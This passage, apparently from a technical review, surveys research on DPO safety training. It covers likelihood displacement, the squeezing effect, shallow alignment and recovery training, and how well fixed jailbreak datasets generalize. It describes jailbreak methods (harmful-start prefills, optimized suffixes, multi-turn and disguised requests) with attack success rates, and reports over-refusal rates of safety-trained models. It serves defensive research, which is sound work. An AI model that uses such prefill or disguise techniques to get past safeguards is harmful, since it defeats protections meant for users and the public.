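In a safety version, a refusal has the features [1, 0], a mildly harmful answer has [½, ½] and a severely harmful answer has [0, 1]. The second feature might measure how much practical help the answer gives someone trying to remove stop signs. With both weights at zero, each answer has a probability of one third. If the only training pair prefers the refusal to the mild answer, each DPO step moves the weights along the difference between those two answers' features, which is [½, −½]. When the weights reach (1, −1), the scores are 1, 0 and −1, and the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and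 0.09. The severe answer's probability falls further than the mild answer's, even though the severe answer appears in no training pair. If the features of all harmful answers were related in this way, a dataset of mild examples would be enough to make severe answers less likely too.

The features might instead track tone, with [1, 0] for casual and [0, 1] for formal and technical. The mild answer would then be a flippant remark, the severe answer would read like an engineering manual, and the polite refusal would fall halfway between them. Training the model to prefer the refusal to the flippant remark would push it toward formality, and the severe answer is the most formal of the three.

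| Features of the refusal, the mild answer and the severe answer | Refusal | Mild | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of those below, before training | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Harm: [1, 0], [½, ½], [0, 1] | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| Severe answer separate: [1, 0, 0], [½, ½, 0], [0, 0, 1] | 58% | 21% | 21% |
| Tone: [½, ½], [1, 0], [0, 1] | 24% | 9% | 67% |

The three trained models have the same DPO loss, about 0.313 at $\beta=1$, because the refusal is 2.7 times as probable as the mild answer in each. When the severe answer has a feature of its own, training never changes its score. Its probability drops to 21% only because the refusal's probability rises, and it stays exactly as probable as the mild answer.

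The tone version has the same arithmetic as Song and colleagues' original example, in which the unseen answer is the best one and DPO makes it more probable while making both answers in the data less probable. (The reward weights printed in that example, 10 and 1, would make the unseen answer the worst of the three. Swapping them gives the result they describe.) They also simulated 100 answers with 16 shared features and trained on 10,000 pairs drawn from half of the answers. Both DPO and online reinforcement learning raised the probability of the best answer, which was in the other half, while the preferred answers in the data became less probable. A falling probability for the chosen answers can therefore be a sign of successful generalization, provided that the probability moves to good answers.

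Another simulation used a separate parameter for each of 500 answers, so that training on one answer carried no information about another. DPO then raised the average probability of the answers outside the data, regardless of their reward. This result is harder to interpret, because plain gradient descent would slightly lower the probabilities of unseen answers if each answer had one free score and all started equally likely. Each step would add to the chosen answer's score exactly what it subtracts from the rejected one's. The rise probably depends on some detail such as the optimizer.

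### How strongly one answer moves another

Nobody writes down a real network's features, but researchers can estimate how strongly training on one example will affect another. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, break the effect of a single training step into three factors:

$$\Delta\log\pi(\cdot\mid x_o)\approx-\eta\,\mathcal{A}(x_o)\,\mathcal{K}(x_o,x_u)\,\mathcal{G}(x_u,y_u)$$

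Here $x_u$ is the example in the training step, $x_o$ is the example we observe and $\eta$ is the step size. $\mathcal{G}$ is the change in scores that would reduce the loss on $x_u$, up to its sign. $\mathcal{K}$ measures how much the two examples depend on the same weights, and $\mathcal{A}$ turns changes in scores into changes in log probability. In the three-answer example, $\mathcal{K}$ is the product of two answers' features. In an image classifier, $\mathcal{K}$ explains why training on a handwritten 4 also makes the label 4 more probable for a 9.

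In language models, training spreads in the helpful way to some extent. Ren and Sutherland trained small models with DPO and tracked the probabilities of reworded answers that never occurred in training. Rewordings of rejected answers lost probability faster than rewordings of chosen ones, so the preference did extend beyond the exact text. But they also found that, during SFT, the models treated all answers written by ChatGPT as similar, however much their meanings differed. This similarity is closer to the tone features than to the harm features, and safety datasets often contain refusals and harmful answers from different writers.

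Training on one prompt also changes the replies to other prompts. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies this analysis to over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, by estimating how training on one prompt shifts the first token of the reply to another prompt. Training a model to refuse one harmful request can make it refuse harmless requests as well as new harmful ones.

### Training that was meant to increase refusals

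In the tone version, the probability of the refusal itself fell from 33% to 24%, although it was the chosen answer. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement, where the average log probability of the chosen answers falls even as the loss falls. They consider it benign if the probability goes to equally good answers, such as reworded refusals, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

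One simple experiment used DPO to train a model on a single prompt, which asked for a one-word answer on whether it agreed with a statement. The chosen answer was "No" and the rejected answer was "Never". In OLMo-1B, a small open model, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely.

This can happen because the network turns the text so far into a list of numbers, called a hidden embedding, and scores each possible next word by comparing the embedding with that word's own vector. A DPO step moves the embedding along the difference between the vectors for "No" and "Never". Subtracting one vector from the other cancels whatever the two words have in common, including most of what makes them both negative. Razin and colleagues prove, in a simplified model of training, that the other words that gain the most probability are those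 whose vectors point along this difference.

A rough illustration places "Yes" at −1, "No" at 1 and "Never" at 2 on a scale of disagreement. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" pushes it toward less disagreement. If the starting probabilities are 60% for "No", 30% for "Never" and 10% for "Yes", a push of one unit multiplies them by $e^{-1}$, $e^{-2}$ and $e^{1}$, and rescaling them to add up to one gives 41%, 8% and 51%. The loss has improved because "No" is now more than five times as probable as "Never", up from twice, but "Yes" has become the most probable answer.

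The reversal in OLMo-1B was short-lived. After five steps, "Yes" had gained 0.40 on average across the eight runs with stable training. By step 25, versions of "no" that begin with a space, which the model treats as separate tokens, had gained the most.

The experiment on refusals is more worrying. Razin and colleagues tried to make two open models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT, refuse more harmful requests, though both already refused most of them. They used about 435 unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, a collection built for testing refusals, and held out 15% for testing. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. If only one answer was a refusal, it was marked as preferred. If both were of the same type, a general reward model chose the preferred answer.

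After one pass of DPO through the training prompts, the refusal rate on those prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The drops on the test prompts were similar. Some of the answers that replaced refusals may be harmless, but the appendix includes prompts for which a model wrote two refusals before training and complied afterward.

The refusal rate dropped on the training prompts themselves, without any jailbreak, so missing prompts can't explain the drop. The answers were also on-policy at the start of training, as in the original DPO recipe. The problem was that for more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so the labels ranked one refusal above another but didn't rank refusing above complying. When Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs with two refusals, the refusal rate dropped as it had on the full dataset.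 It also dropped when they trained only on pairs in which neither answer refused.

### Filtering out pairs that are too similar

To find such pairs before training, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity measure, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $H^+$ be the sum of the hidden embeddings at each token of the chosen answer, and $H^-$ the same sum for the rejected answer. The score is

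$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle H^+,H^-\rangle-\lVert H^+\rVert^2$$

A preference pair's score is high when the rejected answer overlaps with the chosen one at least about as much as the chosen one overlaps with itself. On general preference data, the higher a subset's score, the more the chosen answers' probability fell, as predicted. An obvious alternative, counting the characters or words that differ between the two answers, didn't predict the falls.

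When the refusal data was filtered to the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores, DPO raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Adding to the loss an SFT term for the chosen answers also prevented the drop in refusals but raised them less.

However, the filter keeps very little data, since 5% of around 370 training prompts is fewer than 20 pairs. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusal rates dropped again when more was kept. A smaller dataset also means fewer training steps, which could explain why refusals stopped falling but not why they rose.

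Razin and colleagues also tried pairs from SORRY-Bench itself, in which human raters had labelled one answer as a refusal and the other as compliance. These answers were off-policy, since a varied set of other models had written them. Training on them still caused no displacement and no loss of refusals. The comparison is imperfect because the learning rate was a fifth of the one used for the models' own answers. Still, clearly contrasting pairs from other models did better here than unclear pairs from the model itself, which weakens any simple claim that on-policy answers are safer.

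Razin and colleagues don't claim that displacement always does damage, and they note that many developers have used DPO successfully. Their theory describes only the change at each instant of training and assumes that training can adjust each hidden embedding freely. The refusal experiment shows that displacement can do damage, but it tested only two small models.

### Pushing down an answer that was already unlikely

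A different problem arises when the model would almost never have written the rejected answer. Suppose the next token has four possibilities, with probabilities of 70%, 20%, 9% and 1%, and training pushes down the last one. A gradient step of size $s$ on that token alone lowers its score by $s(1-0.01)$ and raises each other token's score by $s$ times its own current probability, so the most likely token gets the largest increase. With $s=2$, the new probabilities are about 87.4%, 9.2%, 3.3% and 0.04%.

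Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. The rejected token could lose at most one percentage point, but the most likely token gained 17, mostly from the two tokens that training wasn't meant to change. Applying the same push to the most likely token instead lowers it from 70% to 48% and raises all three alternatives.

DPO also pushes the chosen answer up. For two one-token answers with freely adjustable scores, the upward and downward pushes cancel the squeezing exactly. In longer answers, they stop cancelling it once the two texts diverge, because the pushes then apply after different preceding text. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that the effect is more complicated in real training than in their simple analysis.

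They looked for it in Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, trained on 5,000 general preference pairs. During DPO, the chosen answers, the rejected answers and all the rewordings they tracked became less probable. To find out where the probability had gone, they went through the stored chosen answer token by token and recorded the log probability of the model's most probable token at each position. The sum of these log probabilities rose from −113 to −63 within eight passes through the data. The rise shows that the model's predictions had become far more concentrated, although these tokens don't form an answer the model would write by itself, since each was predicted from the stored text before it.

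None of these experiments measured safety. Squeezing would make a model more likely to refuse if its most likely continuation is already a refusal, but if that continuation is compliance, lowering the probability of one rare harmful answer could raise the probability of a more common one.

*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take images as well as text, traces the effect to "easy negatives", rejected answers to which the model already gives low probability. DPO pushes less on a pair once the model clearly favors the preferred answer, but the reduction is often too small. On this account, the problem is the unregulated push on the rejected answer, not preference training as such.

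Ren and Sutherland's remedy is to run SFT on both the chosen and the rejected answers before DPO, so that the rejected ones are no longer rare. Before DPO, the resulting model lost slightly to the ordinary one on general chat, but after four passes of DPO it won 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude. On safety data, this method would first train the model to write harmful answers, a risk few developers would want to take.

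The two explanations imply conflicting ways to build safety pairs. To avoid displacement, a developer would pair a refusal with a clearly different, compliant answer. But a well-behaved model rarely writes such answers, so rejecting one risks squeezing. In the experiment with human-labelled pairs, the clear contrast mattered more, although the experiment did not measure squeezing.

Sampling new answers during training does not remove the coupling between answers either. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that replaces its training answers at every step, and proposes a score for identifying tokens whose updates would do damage.

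### Near-perfect training metrics and no refusals

DPO can also leave a model's behaviour unchanged. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) reports three failed attempts to use it on Manacá-1B, a 1.7-billion-parameter Brazilian-Portuguese model that tended to comply with harmful requests.

One attempt used stored pairs from a Portuguese dataset, and another used pairs from third parties, about 28,400 of them from a single collection. Menezes and colleagues say neither made the model safer, but they give no refusal rates. The remaining attempt, which they documented best, paired good refusals with harmful answers the model had actually given, data they describe as on-policy. A first round of 24 steps had almost no effect. In a second round, with twice the learning rate and 153 steps, accuracy on the training pairs reached nearly 100% and the average reward margin reached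 1.03. The model then refused none of 16 harmful requests kept out of training.

The metrics and the behaviour are compatible. In DPO, accuracy usually means the share of pairs in which training has moved the chosen answer up relative to the rejected one, compared with the reference model, so the refusal can still be the less probable of the two. The reward for the chosen refusals rose by 0.85. With $\beta=0.1$, their log probability therefore rose by 8.5, making them about 4,900 times as probable as before. But an answer's log probability is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities, so the same gain spread evenly over a 40-token refusal would make the opening token only 1.24 times as probable. A model that opened with a refusal 1% of the time would then do so about 1.2% of the time. Menezes and colleagues explain the failure in much the same way, noting that training scored two fixed texts,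 while the model's behaviour depended on how it began an answer when writing freely.

The chosen refusals became more probable, so likelihood displacement was not the problem here. Squeezing might have helped preserve compliance, but Menezes and colleagues didn't track answers outside the training pairs.

A result from one small model is limited evidence. If the true refusal rate had been 17%, a test of 16 requests would still have found no refusals about one time in twenty. The result comes from a single run on the first generation of the model, and the researchers carried it over without repeating it. The metrics went from almost no change in the first round to near perfect in the second, so raising the learning rate further might have changed the behaviour as well. The training pairs came from the model itself, so the run's failure isn't evidence against off-policy data.

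The researchers later trained the second-generation model with SFT on refusals, mixed with helpful and general examples, and it refused 97.2% of 218 harmful requests. So a model of this size could learn to refuse. But the starting model, data and training method had all changed, so the comparison doesn't show that DPO caused the earlier failure.

### Uncontrolled, but not unconstrained

In these experiments, the probabilities of answers that appear in no training pair were partly constrained, because the model uses the same weights for them as for the answers in the data. Some of the changes in probability were predictable. Rewordings of rejected answers lost probability faster than rewordings of chosen ones, and the CHES score identified harmful pairs before training began.

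Preference training leaves answers that appear in no training pair uncontrolled. The developer's label determines only which answer in a pair is favored, while the model's internal features and starting probabilities determine what happens to everything else. The usual training metrics don't reveal the outcome, since the DPO loss improved while Llama-3-8B-Instruct lost more than half of its refusals. Developers can recover some control by choosing pairs that contrast a refusal with compliance, but Razin and colleagues tested this only on plain requests, and the improvement may not carry over to new attack prompts.

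## Does the data cover an answer that has already begun to comply?

The coverage theorems treat an answer as a single choice. A language model writes it token by token, though, so the probability of an answer $y$ with $T$ tokens is a product:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ is everything before token $t$. Each partial answer is a separate situation, in which the model can carry on or change course. A model that refuses the stop-sign question from a blank page may still finish a list of tools that is already half written.

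The DPO loss depends only on the probability of the whole response, which is the product of its token probabilities. Suppose training makes a 100-token harmful response a thousand times less probable. The loss is the same whether the first token accounts for the whole reduction or each token becomes about 7% less probable. But an attacker running an open model can supply the first ten tokens. If training changed only the first token, the model is then as likely to finish the response as it was before training, whereas if training spread the change evenly, the model is still about 500 times less likely to finish that exact response.

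Training lowers the probability of the recorded harmful continuation, but that probability can move to another harmful continuation. Even if it spreads evenly, there is no reason to expect a refusal once the answer has begun to comply, because no ordinary pair contains a harmful start followed by a refusal.

### Safety training mostly changed the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) called this problem shallow safety alignment in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They posted the first version in June 2024, and most later work on the problem builds on the paper. Attackers were already exploiting the effect, for instance with the affirmative openings that Wei and colleagues tested.

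Qi and colleagues compared safety-trained versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with the pretrained models behind them. They took the 330 harmful requests in the HEx-PHI benchmark and generated harmful answers with a copy of GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuned to remove its safeguards. At each position in an answer, they gave both models in each pair the request and the harmful text so far, then computed the KL divergence between their next-token predictions. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later in the answer, where the two models' predictions were nearly the same.

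A second experiment shows why such a small change can make a model seem safe. The pretrained Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When forced to begin with a stock refusal phrase, it did so for only 2.1% to 16.4% of them, depending on the phrase. Pretraining had already taught the model to continue a refusal, so safety training could get most of its effect by teaching it to start one. The safety-trained version opened with one of two stock phrases 96.1% of the time.

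That protection fails when someone other than the model writes the start of the answer. The safety-trained Llama-2 gave a harmful answer in 42.1% of cases when started with five tokens of one, and in 57.0% when started with 40.

Qi and colleagues attribute this to which responses appear in training. People writing example answers don't naturally start to help and then refuse. In RLHF, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never samples a harmful start, so it receives almost no penalty for how it would continue from one. Online sampling can therefore leave the same gap as a stored dataset.

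### Why later tokens move less

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, look for the cause in the gradients. When training raises the log probability of a token with probability $p$, it pushes that token's score up in proportion to $1-p$. For example, the push is 0.98 for a refusal's opening word at 2% probability, but only 0.01 for a word deep in the refusal at 99%. The same factor weakens the downward push on a rejected answer wherever its next token is easy to predict.

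Their theorem assumes that the starting model gives each token after some position $t_c$ a probability above $1-\epsilon$. The gradient of the model's predictions at those positions is then at most $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$, where $C$ limits how fast the scores can change. If the training steps are small enough, SFT and DPO both barely change these later predictions. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) had already offered a similar gradient-based explanation.

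Real answers are less predictable than the theorem requires. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening but settled at around 0.5. With $\epsilon=0.5$ the bound equals $C$, which any prediction would satisfy. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements support only a weaker version of the assumption. The argument explains why training favours early tokens, but it doesn't show that training must leave later ones unchanged.

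### Answers that turn back

The remedy that Qi and colleagues tried was to write the missing examples. A safety recovery example consists of a harmful request $x$, the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer $h$, and then a refusal $r$. Training minimizes

$$-\log\pi_\theta(r\mid x,h_{\le k})$$

so the model learns to refuse from the middle of a harmful answer. Half the time $k$ was zero, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it was a random length from 1 to 100 tokens. The text reads oddly, since it breaks off in the middle of an instruction and apologizes, and neither human writers nor models would be likely to produce it unprompted.

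They built these examples from only 256 harmful requests and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on them, mixing in ordinary instructions to preserve its usefulness. This was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), without preference comparisons. The table gives attack success rates before and after fine-tuning.

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful start, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Harmful start, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
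| Optimized text added to the request, HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimized text added to the request, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Many sampling settings, worst answer counted, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Request disguised as a programming task | 82.5% | 53.5% |

The model's win rate on general instructions slipped from 51.8% to 49.5%.

The first two rows show that what the model learned about harmful starts generalized to new topics and another model's wording. The test requests did not overlap with the training requests. A jailbroken Llama-2 wrote the harmful starts for training, and a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the ones for testing.

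It carried over less well to greater lengths. Qi and colleagues varied the longest start used in training and tested starts of several lengths:

| Longest start in training | 5 tokens | 20 tokens | 40 tokens | 160 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery training | 42.1% | 56.1% | 57.0% | 47.9% |
| 5 tokens | 3.0% | 30.6% | 41.8% | 40.0% |
| 25 tokens | 0.9% | 6.4% | 15.2% | 22.7% |
| 100 tokens | 2.8% | 3.4% | 4.5% | 6.7% |

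Training on openings of up to five tokens did little for a model that was already 40 tokens into a harmful answer. Training on openings of up to 25 tokens still helped at 160 tokens, but much less than at 20.

This experiment doesn't control for the recovery-trained model's extra training on refusals, which might have helped by itself. Lyu and colleagues did control for it by fine-tuning the same chat model on the same requests and refusals, with and without 50-token harmful starts before the refusals. When the model was trained on ordinary refusals, attacks using 25-token harmful starts succeeded 75.3% of the time, and those using 100-token starts succeeded 84.3% of the time. With recovery examples, the rates were 3.8% and 20.9%. Both versions used SFT, so the difference came from the harmful starts in the training data.

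### DOOR splits the DPO loss in two

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, argue that better data isn't enough, because the DPO loss is poorly suited to teaching refusals. If $g=m(y_w)-m(y_l)$ is the gap that training has opened between the refusal and the harmful answer, DPO multiplies the gradient for both by $\sigma(-\beta g)$. At $\beta=0.5$, the value they use, this weight is 0.5 before training and about 0.007 once $g$ reaches 10. The gap can reach 10 just because the harmful answer has become 22,000 times less probable. Training on that pair then almost stops, even though the refusal is no more probable than at the start. They also object that DPO doesn't directly control the probability of answers outside the pair, which is how likelihood displacement can do harm.

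Their alternative, dual-objective optimization for refusal (DOOR), gives each answer its own term:

$$-\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x,\,y_{l,<k})\;-\;\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\big(-\beta\,m(y_l)\big)$$

The left-hand term is recovery training, with $k$ again chosen at random. The right-hand term, negative preference optimization (NPO), makes the harmful answer less probable than it was under the reference model, and its effect weakens as that probability falls. Making the harmful answer less probable no longer stops the model from learning to refuse.

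Using SFT to make the refusal more likely also lowers the probability of every other answer to the prompt. In DPO, this general decrease cancels between the preferred and rejected answers. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the decrease under SFT may help against unfamiliar attacks. Their derivation treats the whole answer as one choice and doesn't include the harmful start of an answer, so it is at best a reason to run the experiment.

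A weighted version, W-DOOR, focuses refusal training on the tokens that matter most. Each token's weight is the ratio of its probability under an ideally safe model to its probability under the reference model, raised to the power $1/\tau$. A larger $\tau$ makes the weights more even. In practice, W-DOOR uses a DPO-trained model in place of the ideal one. With $\tau=5$, a token that the DPO model makes 32 times as probable as the reference model does gets a weight of 2. After a harmful start, words such as "cannot" tend to get high weights because they shift the answer toward refusal.

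The researchers trained two open models on 400 harmful requests, each with a refusal from the original model and a harmful answer from a jailbroken copy. They then measured attack success rates:

| Model | Training | Harmful start | Optimized text | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None added | 54.7% | 30.7% | 52.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | SFT with recovery examples | 7.1% | 14.3% | 51.1% |
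| Llama-3-8B | DPO | 21.0% | 13.3% | 52.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | DOOR | 5.5% | 9.3% | 48.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | W-DOOR | 3.4% | 9.3% | 44.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | None added | 34.6% | 19.0% | 55.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | SFT with recovery examples | 1.0% | 15.6% | 50.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | DPO | 6.0% | 14.8% | 44.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | DOOR | 0.9% | 10.6% | 52.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | W-DOOR | 0.5% | 10.3% | 34.7% |

DOOR clearly beats DPO when the attacker controls the start of the answer. Its advantage is less clear against multi-turn attacks, which move a conversation from a harmless topic to a harmful one over several exchanges. On Llama-3-8B, these attacks succeeded in 49 of 94 test conversations with DPO and 42 with W-DOOR, a difference that could easily be chance. On Gemma-2-2B, W-DOOR improved more over DPO, but plain DOOR did worse than DPO. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the results are weak because the training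 data lacks long conversations.

The researchers prepared these static attacks against the original models and reused them on every trained version, so the table doesn't show how well W-DOOR would resist attacks prepared against it.

### Is it the data or the loss?

On Llama-3-8B, plain SFT on recovery examples lowers the success rate of harmful-start attacks from 54.7% to 7.1%. Adding NPO and the token weights lowers it by less than four more percentage points. Given the control experiment by Lyu and colleagues, most of the gain on this attack probably comes from the data.

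It is harder to tell how much of the gap between DPO and DOOR comes from the data and how much from the loss, because the results don't specify whether that DPO run used recovery examples. In a separate test, Zhao and colleagues compared methods with and without them. Recovery examples helped when the loss was the same, but they helped DPO less than SFT. After a harmful start, the DPO-trained model gave refusal tokens a lower probability than the original model had. So the loss matters too, and it can reduce the benefit of good data.

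But DPO can affect later tokens too. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trains with DPO on data arranged in stages. On average across three models, this staged training suppressed unsafe tokens between positions 20 and 100 of the rejected answers 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO. The models also resisted harmful starts better.

Recovery examples show that offline data can narrow this gap in coverage. Qi and colleagues collected the requests, harmful starts and refusals before training, with no online sampling and no adversary generating new prompts. A developer could also store these examples as preference pairs, with the request and harmful start as the context and a refusal marked as chosen over a harmful continuation.

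Online sampling might even be a poor way to fill this gap. If a model begins to comply with a harmful request once in 10,000 answers, 100,000 samples would contain about ten harmful starts. An online method could instead sample continuations of a stored harmful start, but the prefix coverage would then come from the stored start.

### Starts that are still missing

The best-documented gap is long harmful openings. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma-2-9B the first 500 tokens of harmful answers from four benchmarks and checked the next 50 tokens for refusal phrases. The ordinary model refused at most 1.3% of the time, and a recovery-trained version refused 47.0% to 61.3% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4, which they consider strongly aligned at depth, refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens. They describe the result as an arms race over length.

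When they interrupted the answer with the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate rose above 95% without retraining, even 500 tokens into the answer. The model could apparently still detect the harm, but its ability to refuse was tied to the point where answers usually begin.

Harmful text can also appear later in an answer. Lyu and colleagues placed a harmful passage partway through a refusal the model had begun. Against the model trained on harmful starts, 25-token passages succeeded 18.4% of the time and 100-token passages 34.3%. The rates were 3.8% and 20.9% when the harmful text came first. They then trained with each example's passage at whichever of 32 positions the model most favored continuing the harm. This cut the rates for mid-refusal passages to 2.7% and 5.9%, but did not improve on ordinary recovery training when the harmful text came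 first.

Other starts don't look harmful yet. The short story about the stop sign could run for a page before it names a tool, and a recovery example cut from an openly harmful answer doesn't show where such a story should stop. Adding more early cuts could teach the model to refuse after innocent text. Zhao and colleagues suspect that some of their randomly cut starts contained nothing harmful. With W-DOOR, Llama-3-8B refused 44.0% of harmless requests, up from 40.9% for the original model.

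Some newer methods have the model reassess safety as it writes, so that the training data needs to cover fewer kinds of opening. *Safety Alignment Can Be Not Superficial With Explicit Safety Signals* (Li and Kim, 2025) has the model assess both the request and its own partial answer during generation, which adds less than 20% overhead. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), which targets multi-turn attacks, the model writes an assessment and commits to a decision before it replies. This spreads the effect of training over the whole assessment, but overwriting the decision still makes the reply safer or less safe, so the decision becomes a new target for an attacker who controls that part of the text.

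Qi and colleagues did not present recovery examples as a complete defense. In Princeton University's *Why it’s so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots*, their co-author Prateek Mittal calls deep alignment necessary but not sufficient. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), which moves part of safety training into pretraining, still describes deep alignment as an open challenge. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) tested more than 20 ways of supplying the start of an answer and found that such attacks worked consistently against all the major open-weight models of the time. Some large reasoning models resisted generic starts, but starts tailored to the particular model still worked.

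## How well does a fixed set of attacks protect against new ones?

A developer can add the encoded stop-sign question and every other published jailbreak to the training data, but attackers will then look for something else. The dataset is much more useful if training on some kinds of attack also makes the model refuse harmful requests that use other kinds. To find out whether it does, researchers have to keep whole kinds of attack out of training, because testing new requests with the kinds already in the training data wouldn't show it.

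### Egida keeps attack styles and topics apart

Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*. They gathered 2,949 dangerous requests from nine public datasets, removed near-duplicates and labelled them with 27 topics. They then applied 20 attack styles, many of which are templates that wrap a request in something else, such as a fictional scene or a programming task. The resulting dataset, Egida, contains 61,830 prompts, including the original requests.

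Training used eleven of the styles and six broad topics, such as cybercrime and violent crime. The test set combines the other nine styles with three other topics: illegal weapons and substances, non-violent crime, and health. To make the test hard, the researchers reserved for it the two styles that had drawn the most unsafe answers from the original models.

The rejected answers in the offline DPO data were unsafe answers that each model had given to the training prompts, so every prompt in a model's data had already jailbroken that model. The chosen answers were safe replies from two unrelated models, Mistral 7B and Phi 3 Small.

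The researchers trained two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, open models that their developers had already trained with DPO. Each model's dataset held between 2,153 and 6,410 pairs, depending on how often the model had failed. Training on the full dataset lowered the attack success rate on the held-out styles and topics by 10 to 30 percentage points, and the researchers reported a success rate of around 5% afterwards for the most successful attack style. Most of the gain came from the first 2,000 pairs, except in the smaller Qwen model, which kept improving steadily. The largest runs cost about $3 for the small models and $20 for the large ones.

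The strongest evidence in favor of a fixed dataset is that nine attack styles missing from it became less successful. This contradicts a strict reading of Paulus and colleagues' claim that such a dataset leaves a model open to attacks it doesn't include.

This result has three limitations, though. One published attack tool supplied two of the training styles and one of the test styles, so not every held-out attack was wholly new. The attacks were also static. Finally, the classifier that scored the answers, Llama Guard 3, agreed with human labels 77.7% of the time. That is slightly more often than the human raters agreed with one another, but the remaining disagreement makes a success rate near 5% a rough figure.

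### More pairs mattered more than more styles

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues trained models on between one and 12 attack styles and between one and six topics. Greater variety lowered the attack success rate in some cases, but not significantly, and the number of training pairs had a stronger effect. If the dataset worked by covering attack styles, adding styles should have helped a lot.

We can think of two explanations. Training may have taught the models to recognize a harmful request however it is disguised, in which case a few disguises would be enough. Or it may have made the models more likely to refuse in general, which would also lower the success rate of every attack, old or new. We can't tell from the pairs which happened, because every prompt in them is harmful and no pair penalizes refusing a harmless request.

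Tests of over-refusal give some evidence for the better explanation. Three of the four models refused about as many prompts after training as before on OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that look harmful. The exception was Llama 3.1 70B, which was also the safest of the four. Its refusal rate rose above 20% with close to 4,000 pairs. When the researchers added data from other sources, for a total of 50,000 examples, Llama 3.1 8B refused up to 35% of the main OR-Bench prompts and 70% of a harder subset. Qwen 2.5 72B's refusal rate stayed stable even with 100,000 examples.

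These figures come from matching answers against a list of refusal phrases, and the researchers warn that this method also counts an answer as a refusal if it apologizes and then helps. A model could also have learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak template, harmless or not, and OR-Bench wouldn't reveal this unless its prompts used such templates. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues advise against adding harmless examples to the training data, though that would be an obvious precaution.

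The effect of training also depended heavily on the model. With 1,000 pairs, Llama 3.1 8B became safer than Qwen 2.5 72B, a model nine times its size. The researchers found no explanation in the developers' technical reports. The most effective attacks differed between models too, even within one family. A developer therefore can't assume that a dataset that closed the gaps in one model will close them in another.

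### Training on plain requests alone

A simpler approach would be to train on plain harmful requests and hope that refusals carry over to disguised ones. *Beyond Routine Compliance* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how far they carry over, although it used SFT rather than preference training. The researchers fine-tuned three small reasoning models on 2,500 openly harmful requests and 2,500 sensitive but harmless ones, with no jailbreaks among them.

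One of the tests used WildJailbreak, a 2024 dataset. Liwei Jiang and colleagues built it by collecting tactics that real users had tried against chatbots and applying them to harmful and harmless requests. The table shows the share of answers to WildJailbreak attacks that a classifier labelled unsafe or controversial.

| Training | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
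| None added | 83% | 82% | 77% |
| Plain safety data | 83% | 74% | 65% |
| Trick questions | 72% | 64% | 47% |
| Trick questions, then plain safety data | 73% | 53% | 41% |

Plain safety data didn't help one model and helped the other two only moderately. The trick questions helped more, although very few of them were about safety. They have a false premise or a hidden catch, such as whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. Wang and colleagues collected 72,000 of them from a Chinese forum, on the theory that a model that learns to look past misleading wording will also look past the disguise on a harmful request.

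If they are right, a dataset can improve a model's resistance to disguises without containing any jailbreaks. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the data, because the models trained on their own sampled answers to the trick questions and on stored answers for the safety data. Each configuration also had only one training run, and attacks still succeeded 41% of the time against the best one.

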